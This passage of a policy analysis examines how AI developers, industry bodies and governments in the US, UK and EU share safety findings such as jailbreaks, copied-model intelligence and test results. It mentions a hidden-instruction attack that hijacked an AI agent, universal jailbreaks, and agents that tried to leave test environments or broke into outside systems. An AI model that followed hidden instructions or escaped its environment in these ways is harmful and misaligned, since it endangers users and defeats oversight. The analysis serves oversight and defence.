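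The June 2026 testimony to Congress is less clear-cut. Meserole said he would not advocate specific policy measures, but he then advised policymakers to strengthen existing sharing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels", and the Forum runs one of them. The advice may be right, since companies take years to trust a new host. But a rival platform, or an agency that wanted its own, would have reason to call it lobbying.

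### The March 2025 agreement

The Forum began by helping to share material its members were already publishing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, Forum staff helped notify the right researchers at the other firms. Meanwhile, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers from the member firms spent about a year working out what else the firms could share and what legal protection they would need. All the members signed the resulting agreement. Meserole calls it a voluntary "side agreement", so a member that keeps a finding to itself is probably not breaking it.

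The agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended operation, such as the pathogen jailbreak or poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and the information covered includes who may be behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

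The 2015 Act is poorly suited to information about dangerous capabilities, so members who share such information rely on their contract with each other for protection. The contract can bind the six firms to secrecy, but it can't stop an outsider from suing one of them or a court from ordering a firm to hand over a document.

The agreement does not appear to cover ordinary fraud, biased decisions or chatbots that encourage self-harm, although these hurt more people today than AI-designed pathogens do. The Frontier Model Forum says it keeps the scope narrow so that teams building defences against a particular risk receive information they can use. The agreement has no separate category for near misses. If an AI agent tried to leave its test environment, each company would have to decide whether that counted as a warning about model autonomy.

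The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. It has nine permitted uses:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training to close known safety gaps, including with synthetic data |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
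| Model evaluations | Design safety tests and red-team exercises |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Study responsible development and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot misuse, unauthorised access or odd behaviour |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

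Some of these rules are easier to follow than others. A firm that receives a jailbreak and repairs its own model has clearly followed them. But a firm might also train its model on a rival's collection of dangerous biology prompts, to teach it to tell a student's question from an attacker's. The agreement allows this, but the model will then also refuse fewer students, which makes it a better product. No contract can separate the safety benefit from the commercial one, and an engineer who has read how a rival tests for a dangerous ability can't forget it when she returns to commercial work.

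A breach would be as hard to prove as withholding, because the recipient would hold the evidence. The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not the contract itself, so outsiders can't tell what penalty, if any, a breach carries.

The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It does not explain in its public summaries who at each firm can open a submission, or whether recipients learn which firm sent it. A company's decision to share an embarrassing flaw could depend on whether recipients would know who sent it.

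Sharing began as a pilot among the six members. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to include non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, and to set up further channels with governments where needed. In May it was still working on including other companies and exploring the government channels. Officials can already hear from individual members, since many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, but hearing from one company at a time doesn't show them what the six have learned together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have also endorsed a non-binding, France-led declaration on sharing warnings of serious incidents, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

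### What the Forum has delivered

In its February update, the Frontier Model Forum reported the exchange of jailbreak collections and safety protocols. It also credited the agreement with documents on how models should answer dual-use prompts and datasets for testing whether they answer that way. In May it claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

The May brief gives no counts or examples either, so these remain the Forum's own claims, and no outside audit is publicly known. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records the agreement, but it apparently relies on the Forum's announcement and was published before the Forum had reported any results.

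The Forum could publish useful statistics without helping attackers, such as the number of findings members submitted in a year, the share of those that also worked on another member's model, and the typical time from submission to repair. Readers can't tell from its current claims whether all six firms have sent in hundreds of jailbreaks or two of them have exchanged a handful.

There is indirect evidence that the members work together on jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Security experts from the member companies contributed to the framework, which is open for public comment until 21 December 2026. Hart Rossman, a security executive at Amazon Web Services, said that until now there had been no agreed method for assessing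 how much harm a jailbreak could do. If so, for more than a year the members had no common way to tell each other which jailbreaks to fix first.

Researchers outside the member firms can't submit findings to the exchange directly. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many frontier developers before release. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that even he gets uneven results when he reports a flaw: companies listen, but they dispute how serious it is, set their own timetable for a repair and don't promise to act. He and his co-authors found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. A researcher whose jailbreak works on all six members' models therefore has to report it to each company separately, or hope that the first one passes it on to the others.

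### Sharing intelligence about copied models

The best-known reported use of the Forum concerns copying models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to many questions. Companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling another company's model without permission is called "adversarial distillation".

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models. Two days later, FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, said that the companies had "announced" the plan. That overstates what was known. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’*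 (2026) credited the news to Bloomberg. The reports named only three of the Forum's six members.

Sharing could help one company catch a copier that another has already detected. Suppose a copier spreads its questions over thousands of accounts so that no single account looks unusual. One company notices that the accounts use the same payment details and closes them, and the copier then opens new accounts with a rival. If the first company has shared the payment details and the pattern of questions, the rival can find the new accounts in days.

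The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* argues that copying a model is a security risk because it transfers the model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could use copying to speed up their own AI development, and that hackers linked to their governments could then use the results against the United States. He also said that if a copier releases its model openly, criminals anywhere can run it without safeguards.

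The argument is stronger for some abilities than for others. If the original model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, its answers won't directly teach the copy to do so. But developers sell programming skill to everyone, and a copy that learns to find bugs from millions of ordinary answers can also find them for an attacker. Meserole notes that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer accused of copying American models, have been used in cyberattacks. This would be better evidence if someone had shown that the abilities the attackers used came from copying.

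The companies also have a great deal of money at stake. Tech Brew asks why anyone would pay a premium for Claude, Anthropic's model, if a cheap Chinese model is in effect a copy of it. It adds that American law doesn't grant copyright in AI outputs, so the companies have had to describe copying as a breach of their terms of service. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) treats Anthropic's dispute with the Chinese company Alibaba as a question about how well Anthropic can defend its lead before it sells shares to the public.

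Chinese critics see a political motive as well. State media called Bloomberg's report evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress", according to Semafor. A centre at Fudan University points out that the accusations of copying came with arguments for American controls on chip exports. These critics have their own interest, but a company can have both a real security concern and a commercial motive.

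The Forum's public summaries of the agreement don't make clear whether it covers this sharing. Copying through accounts that break the terms of service could count as "unauthorized access", and a list of suspected copiers looks like information about threats. But recipients may use threat information only for safety and security. Closing the accounts of a group that is copying a model's hacking skills would fit that restriction well, but if Google used the same intelligence to stop a start-up from building a cheap bookkeeping assistant, its purpose would be mainly commercial. Outsiders would need to know which cases the members pass on, and whether they also warn developers outside the Forum who are targeted by the same copiers.

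The April reports are weak evidence that the Forum works for safety information in general. In the six-firm example, sharing is hard because a firm must give something up to help its competitors. A company that warns other members about a copier gives up little, reveals no failure of its own, and harms a competitor that no member wants to help. Companies could share such warnings eagerly and still keep quiet about a dangerous flaw in their own models.

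### Partnership on AI and MLCommons

The two other established bodies admit far more kinds of members and publish most of their work. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and promised outsiders an equal share in its leadership. The board it named in January 2017 combined company scientists with independent members from the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation and universities, among others. One of the independent seats went to Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI, a non-profit at the time.

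The Partnership's best-known work on frontier models is its 2023 guidance on deploying them safely, which recommends different precautions for different kinds of model and release. It also started the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of harm that a separate organisation now runs. Both are public. But seats on the board don't guarantee influence over the companies. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, saying it had found no evidence that the Partnership had changed how its corporate members behaved.

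MLCommons is an engineering consortium that grew out of shared speed tests for AI hardware. Its founding board in 2020 included a Harvard professor and representatives of Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia. Alibaba's presence sets its membership apart from the Forum's. American and Chinese competitors can agree on how to measure a model without sharing methods for attacking it.

The consortium's main safety test, AILuminate, checks how models respond to potentially harmful prompts. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced a companion test for jailbreaks in October 2025. Testers score a model under normal conditions, then apply a range of attack techniques and score it again by the same rules. The drop in score is called the "Resilience Gap". For example, a model that answers safely 95% of the time in normal use and 60% under attack has a gap of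 35 percentage points.

Customers can use the MLCommons score to compare models, and critics can examine how MLCommons produced it. People outside the Frontier Model Forum cannot use or examine the information its members exchange. But a score gives an engineer little help in deciding which prompts to block, and MLCommons, with its varied membership, would be a poor place to share a working pathogen jailbreak. The Forum can share one because its membership is small and bound to secrecy, which is also why outsiders have to take its results on trust.

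### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want an industry body that sets rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before public release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea, the same article reported. Their working group had met several times since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026).

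The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The founders have not decided whether it would also test models itself, according to *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* in the Bengali daily Prothom Alo. The same article reports that the founders approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science director, about the post of chief executive.

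The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can expel them from the business. It can do so because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

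The AI version would have no such supervisor. According to Stan, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft presidential order did not win enough support inside the administration. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said he would welcome a federal framework but that the leading developers had to create a standards body even without government backing, etnet reported.

Without legal backing, the Authority could not compel anyone to join, and the companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have. Its harshest penalty would probably be to withdraw a certificate, which would matter only if customers or insurers required one. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave. The founders would also fund the body that judges them, while smaller competitors would face standards shaped by the three largest developers, with no government supervisor to hear their appeals. Aidan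 Gomez of Cohere had this influence over standards in mind when he accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel".

The Authority would also need to keep its work separate from the Forum's. All three founders belong to both. If the Authority could refuse a company a certificate because of a jailbreak the company had shared through the Forum, companies would have a new reason not to share jailbreaks. However, a separate body that collected incident reports could show outsiders whether the same failures kept happening at different firms, which the Forum does not do.

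As of the start of December 2026, no reliable report has confirmed that the Authority has launched. A news aggregator reported a launch in October, but the original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, described only a hope of launching by the end of the year or early in 2027. Under a separate voluntary accord with the White House, the founders and three other companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will therefore probably choose their auditors before the Authority can certify any.

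## United States government platforms

The planned Standards Authority would have no government supervisor. American agencies also run sharing platforms themselves, where officials decide who takes part and what happens to a submission. Since 2024 they have tried or proposed four designs:

| Design | Host | Who takes part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consortium | NIST | More than 200 companies, universities and other bodies | Staff time, expertise and comments on drafts | Public guidance |
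| Testing agreements | CAISSI | Five frontier developers, each under its own agreement | Models, often before release | Findings for the developer and a few public reports |
| Clearinghouse (Gold Eagle) | The Treasury and CISA, with the Department of War | Volunteers from the AI industry, open-source projects and critical infrastructure | Software flaws | Checked and ranked cases, and patches |
| AI-ISAC (proposed) | Department of Homeland Security | Critical infrastructure companies | Threats to AI security | Warnings |

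### The open consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024. More than 200 organisations joined at the start, and membership later passed 280. Members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, as well as banks, universities, civil-society groups and local governments. Each member signed a cooperative research agreement with NIST.

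The consortium's five working groups covered managing the risks of generative AI, identifying synthetic content, measuring what models can do, red-teaming, and safety and security. Members contributed expertise and staff time rather than secret findings, which was sensible because a working jailbreak sent to 280 organisations would soon leak.

During the consortium's first year, NIST published guidance on several of the same subjects. One document, on preventing the misuse of powerful models, had gone through two drafts by January 2025. It advised developers to consider how people might misuse a model before building it, protect the model from theft, and collect evidence of misuse after release. NIST also took public comments on its drafts, so it is hard to say how much the consortium contributed to them.

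The consortium's purpose changed under the new administration. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it wanted from them. NIST now asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Three months later the Commerce Secretary removed "safety" from the institute's name. The government could change the consortium's subject without asking its members, even those that had assigned staff to work on fairness in 2024. The consortium has had a low public profile since then, and it is unclear how many of its working groups still meet.

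### Testing agreements with single developers

CAISI learns about models by testing them under voluntary agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. This group of five only partly overlaps with the Frontier Model Forum, which includes Amazon and Meta but not xAI.

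Developers supply some models with reduced safeguards, which lets testers measure a model's dangerous abilities directly. If an ordinary model refuses to tell a tester how to make a pathogen more dangerous, she learns only that the safeguard worked that time. She doesn't learn whether the model could have given a correct answer, which will matter if someone later finds a jailbreak.

AI developers may need government help to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, because some of the facts that would show whether a weapons recipe works are classified and few people at AI companies are allowed to see them. In November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute set up a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to bring in experts from elsewhere in government. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included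 the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members jointly test models in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. No company belongs to TRAINS, so it shares knowledge within government rather than among developers.

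The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's announcement of that month's agreements. OpenAI has given the clearest public example of what a developer gets in return. In September 2025 it wrote that the centre's testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with hidden instructions that the agent would read, an attacker could take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Its account gives details that the Frontier Model Forum's claims lack, though a company has reason to praise a government partner.

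The public has seen few results like this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. In late 2024, however, the centre and its British counterpart published tests of one model from each company. In September 2025 the centre published a fuller report on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre needed no agreement to test DeepSeek's models because anyone can download them. Publishing an embarrassing report on an American partner would be riskier, since the partner could stop supplying models.

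By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether, according to an Associated Press story carried by the Argentine newspaper La Nación. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. The centre could still help the developers it tests, for example by noticing that the pathogen jailbreak works on models from all five companies. However, the public announcements do not explain whether staff who found the jailbreak while testing one company's model could warn the other four, or would first need that company's permission.

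### The centre's move towards the White House

Companies decide what to tell an agency partly by who else might read it, and at CAISSI that has become harder to predict. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information on 12 October, said that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

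On 8 November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work at the centre. Trump has since fired Cairncross and replaced him with Kirsten Davies, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*, so at least one of the reporting lines described in October has already changed.

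Critics fear that officials could alter or bury the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the centre as acting director.

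Informal reporting is an obstacle to sharing even if nobody interferes with a finding. A written agreement can limit which officials see a developer's test results and how they use them. If staff also brief the White House by phone, the developer cannot tell whether officials are following those limits. Anthropic has particular reason to care because it spent part of 2026 in a dispute with the administration over who could use one of its models.

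### How Gold Eagle handles a report

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to work with the NSA, CISA and volunteers from industry to form a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. One of its tasks is to "deconflict" scanning, which means stopping several organisations from searching the same software for the same flaws.

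The need arises because AI models find flaws faster than people can fix them. TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found about 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month of a joint project with other companies. Some had gone unnoticed for decades.

After Gold Eagle launched in July, CISA and the Treasury introduced software to take in the reports of software flaws that companies send it, check that the flaws are real and remove duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). The checks are needed because an AI model can describe a convincing flaw that does not exist. Duplicates may occur when several companies use similar models to examine the same program, such as a free spreadsheet reader used by hundreds of banks, and describe the same flaw in different words.

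If the report passes, it opens a case in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which CISA already used. VINCE supports coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw and the maker of the software keep it quiet while they prepare a fix. Carnegie Mellon University developed the system in 2020. On 17 September 2026 CISA switched to VINCE-NT, a new version that it manages itself (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, 2026). There, a CISA case manager can bring the security company and the program's maintainers together, share the evidence with them and help draft a public advisory.

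The maintainers then have to write a patch, and the banks have to install it. Gold Eagle cannot force either to act, and SC Media describes it as a way to coordinate repairs rather than order them. CISA can put some pressure on a supplier that ignores it, because its disclosure policy allows it to publish a flaw as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact the supplier. But publication also alerts attackers, so it is a poor way to pressure a supplier that consists of two volunteers maintaining a free program in their spare time.

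This route partly answers who runs Gold Eagle from day to day, which the administration had not said at the launch, since reports that qualify end up with CISA's case managers. CISA presents Gold Eagle as an extra channel, so companies can still report flaws to the agency directly. The pathogen jailbreak would not fit this route easily, because someone who could judge the biology would have to check it, and fixing it would mean changing a model's training or filters rather than issuing a patch that banks could install.

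### Doubts about the clearinghouse

Security specialists mostly doubted that finding and sorting flaws was where help was needed. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that coordination "does not create the engineers" or the time needed to install patches. He pointed to CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. It has more than 1,600 entries, and federal agencies miss its deadlines even though they are required to meet them.

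Suppose the maintainers of a group of programs receive 1,000 reports a month, of which 400 are duplicates, and can repair 300 flaws. If Gold Eagle removes the duplicates, the maintainers no longer waste time reading them, but they still have 600 real flaws to repair and fall behind by 300 every month. Now suppose attackers are already using 50 of the 600. If the maintainers repair flaws in random order, they will fix about 25 of those 50 in the first month. With a good ranking, they will fix all 50. The backlog will still grow by 300, but it will include none of the flaws that attackers were already using.

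Experts quoted in August in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) similarly considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Joshua Copeland, a cybersecurity director who spoke to TechTarget, wanted minimum standards of evidence, independent checks and a ranking that gives weight to flaws already being exploited. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt said that defenders would need to see how the models rank severity and who is taking part. At the launch, SC Media named Anthropic as a likely participant.

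A lack of money could also limit the programme. The Congressional Research Service found that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year. Sorting reports costs less than fixing the problems they describe, but checking thousands of machine-written reports still takes skilled people.

Another worry is theft. Tyler Fordham of the software security company Dark Wolf told TechTarget that a store of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a hostile government. Cybernews reported that in November hackers got into some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau. Nothing links that breach to Gold Eagle, which may use different systems, but a company considering whether to send an unpatched flaw to a Treasury programme will probably ask about it.

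As of early December, neither the Treasury nor CISA appears to have published results for Gold Eagle, so the programme's value is still a matter of opinion. The most informed opinion so far is lukewarm. The new VINCE-NT produces statistics on cases, so CISA should be able to report how many Gold Eagle submissions were genuine, how many were duplicates and how long suppliers took to fix the rest.

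### The framework for testing before release

The same order asked for a voluntary framework, due on 1 August, under which developers would show the government their most capable models early. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished it but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The public still had not seen it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the government has kept important parts of it secret since.

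Under the order, the government runs classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as hospitals and banks can use the model to find their own security flaws before attackers do. The order requires appropriate rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and use, and states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

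Sam Altman has said that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, under the framework. The government may share its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". That could include warning a rival developer about a dangerous ability that its next model will probably share, or it could mean only reporting privately to the model's own developer. The government does not have to publish the results.

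The choice of partners has commercial consequences, because a bank that gets an exceptionally good bug-finding tool a month before its competitors has an advantage. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that sued four federal agencies to obtain the framework, wanted to know who takes part, on what terms, and under what legal authority. A White House spokesperson replied that the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

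The lawsuit has produced little. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the Office of the National Cyber Director refused later in the autumn to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

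There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer could train its model to do well on them, and an attacker could learn from them. These reasons apply much less to the rules of participation. An attacker would learn nothing from a list of permitted uses, and a smaller developer would want to read it before deciding whether to submit a model.

It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' compliance. A developer that has seen this happen to a rival may submit its model because it fears a similar order. The government would then have more models to test, but developers might be less candid about them, because the officials they warn could also act against their products.

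### The proposed AI-ISAC

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share warnings about threats to AI security among critical infrastructure companies. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the center, working with CAISI and the National Cyber Director. More than sixteen months later, the department does not appear to have opened it. Gold Eagle has taken over part of the job, since it also receives security information from AI companies and infrastructure operators, but it handles software flaws rather than warnings about who is attacking whom.

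The IT-ISAC, the centre for information technology companies, has argued that the government should use existing centres. The Action Plan lends this some support, as it separately recommended that federal agencies use existing mechanisms when sharing known AI vulnerabilities with companies.

The IT-ISAC's argument against a new centre is persuasive for ordinary attacks. A bank that finds hidden text hijacking its AI agent can already warn other banks through the financial industry's centre. If a new centre asked for the same report, the bank's staff would have to write it twice or choose which centre to tell. The new centre would also have to earn its members' trust from scratch. However, the IT-ISAC has an interest in opposing a new centre, which might compete with it for members and attention.

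However, most existing centres serve one industry, while the same AI model may be used in all of them. If a flaw in a widely used model caused one odd event at each of three banks, two hospitals and a power company, the banks' centre would learn of three events, the hospitals' centre of two, and the power companies' centre of one, which would look like an accident. Someone has to connect these six events. A new AI-ISAC could do this, but so could a small team that compares reports from the existing centres, which already exchange warnings through a national council.

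Neither version would clearly help with the pathogen jailbreak. The Action Plan referred to threats to AI security, and the existing centres deal mainly with attacks on their members, but a prompt that makes a model explain dangerous biology threatens people who don't belong to any centre.

### The task force and the Accord

Two newer arrangements are broader than any of these platforms. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a government task force named after his preferred term for AI. It is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil-society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also has a role.

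CISA, whose staff handle reports from Gold Eagle, has no evident place in the body that coordinates the government's contacts with the companies that would send those reports. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the appointments frame model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He thought this framing would overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. It would probably also affect what companies report, since an intelligence chief will be more interested in a foreign group stealing a model than in a chatbot that harms its users.

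Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary company promises, on 29 September. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators told NPR that tests often fail to predict how a model will behave outside the test. They also described an unequal relationship with the companies they assess, since a company can limit what an evaluator sees or stop using that evaluator.

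On 3 December members of the task force met the companies and set dates, as CNA (2026) reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models and keep them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
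| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls address a real danger, since several developers' agents broke into outside systems in 2026. They would also produce records of precursors, such as agents' failed attempts to leave a test environment. But none of the reported milestones involves the companies comparing those records or sending them to CAISSI, CISA or the task force. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

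On the public evidence, neither arrangement creates a duty to share safety information. The task force coordinates the government's side of discussions, and the Accord covers what each company does internally. An auditor's contract will determine whether it may share its findings with anyone besides its client. If an auditor discovers the pathogen jailbreak in February 2027, its client could meet every one of these milestones without its rivals or the government learning of it.

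## Platforms in other countries and between governments

Other governments, like the American agencies, need knowledge that companies hold. Some rely on companies to share it voluntarily, as CAISI does. Others can fine companies that withhold it, which changes what those companies are willing to say.

### The United Kingdom

The British government tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute, which it founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Like CAISSI, the institute cannot order a developer to hand over a model, but it has much more money.

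Developers were slow to give the institute voluntary access. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only large developer to have allowed it anything like access before release. By September 2025 OpenAI said it had given British testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models that don't refuse requests, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. The testers sent back more than a dozen detailed reports on ways around the biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI said it responded with software fixes, changes to policy enforcement, and further training for the classifiers that screen conversations. Anthropic wrote the same month that one attack found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability.

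The pathogen jailbreak is the kind of flaw these testers look for. As with CAISSI, it is unclear whether they could warn a second developer about it. They could avoid naming the first developer by trying the jailbreak on every model they test and telling each company only how its own model did.

The institute also publishes results without naming the models. In May 2024 it reported tests of five models under colour names such as "Red" and "Purple", and found all five highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. Testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, for every system they examined. This took them about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

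De-identification makes it easier for the institute to publish bad news, since developers that volunteer their models don't have to fear embarrassment. It also means a hospital choosing between two models can't tell which one took 10 minutes to break. But anyone can download and use the institute's testing software, Inspect, for free.

### The European Union

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The code sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, these duties include assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

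Signatories of the code can join a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The taskforce is already operating and mainly helps companies apply the code consistently. Members can also comment on the Office's planned guidance and discuss how new technology affects the code. For example, a developer might ask how many jailbreak attempts count as an adequate test, and its competitors would hear the answer.

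The Commission chairs these discussions and is also the regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If that company thinks describing a failure to the taskforce creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost of speaking up is €600,000, probably far more than the cost of the engineers' time. In the earlier example of six firms, sharing collapsed when the cost of a report rose from 2 to 5, and fear of a fine could easily cause a rise that large.

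But the same powers make withholding information riskier. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it has a chance of finding what a company left out. A voluntary platform can do neither. A company that hides something the law requires it to disclose now risks a fine as well as its reputation, but its lawyers will usually prefer that it not share information when disclosure is optional.

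A taskforce chaired by a regulator is therefore suited to discussing methods and the meaning of rules, but not to disclosing failures that nobody has asked about. The AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but that requirement does not protect companies from penalties for what they disclose. The Commission could make disclosure safer by promising not to base fines on what companies say in the taskforce, or by having a separate body host the discussions. Both options would have drawbacks. For example, a company could disclose a serious breach in the taskforce to shield itself from a fine, so the promise would have to exclude anything the law already required the company to report.

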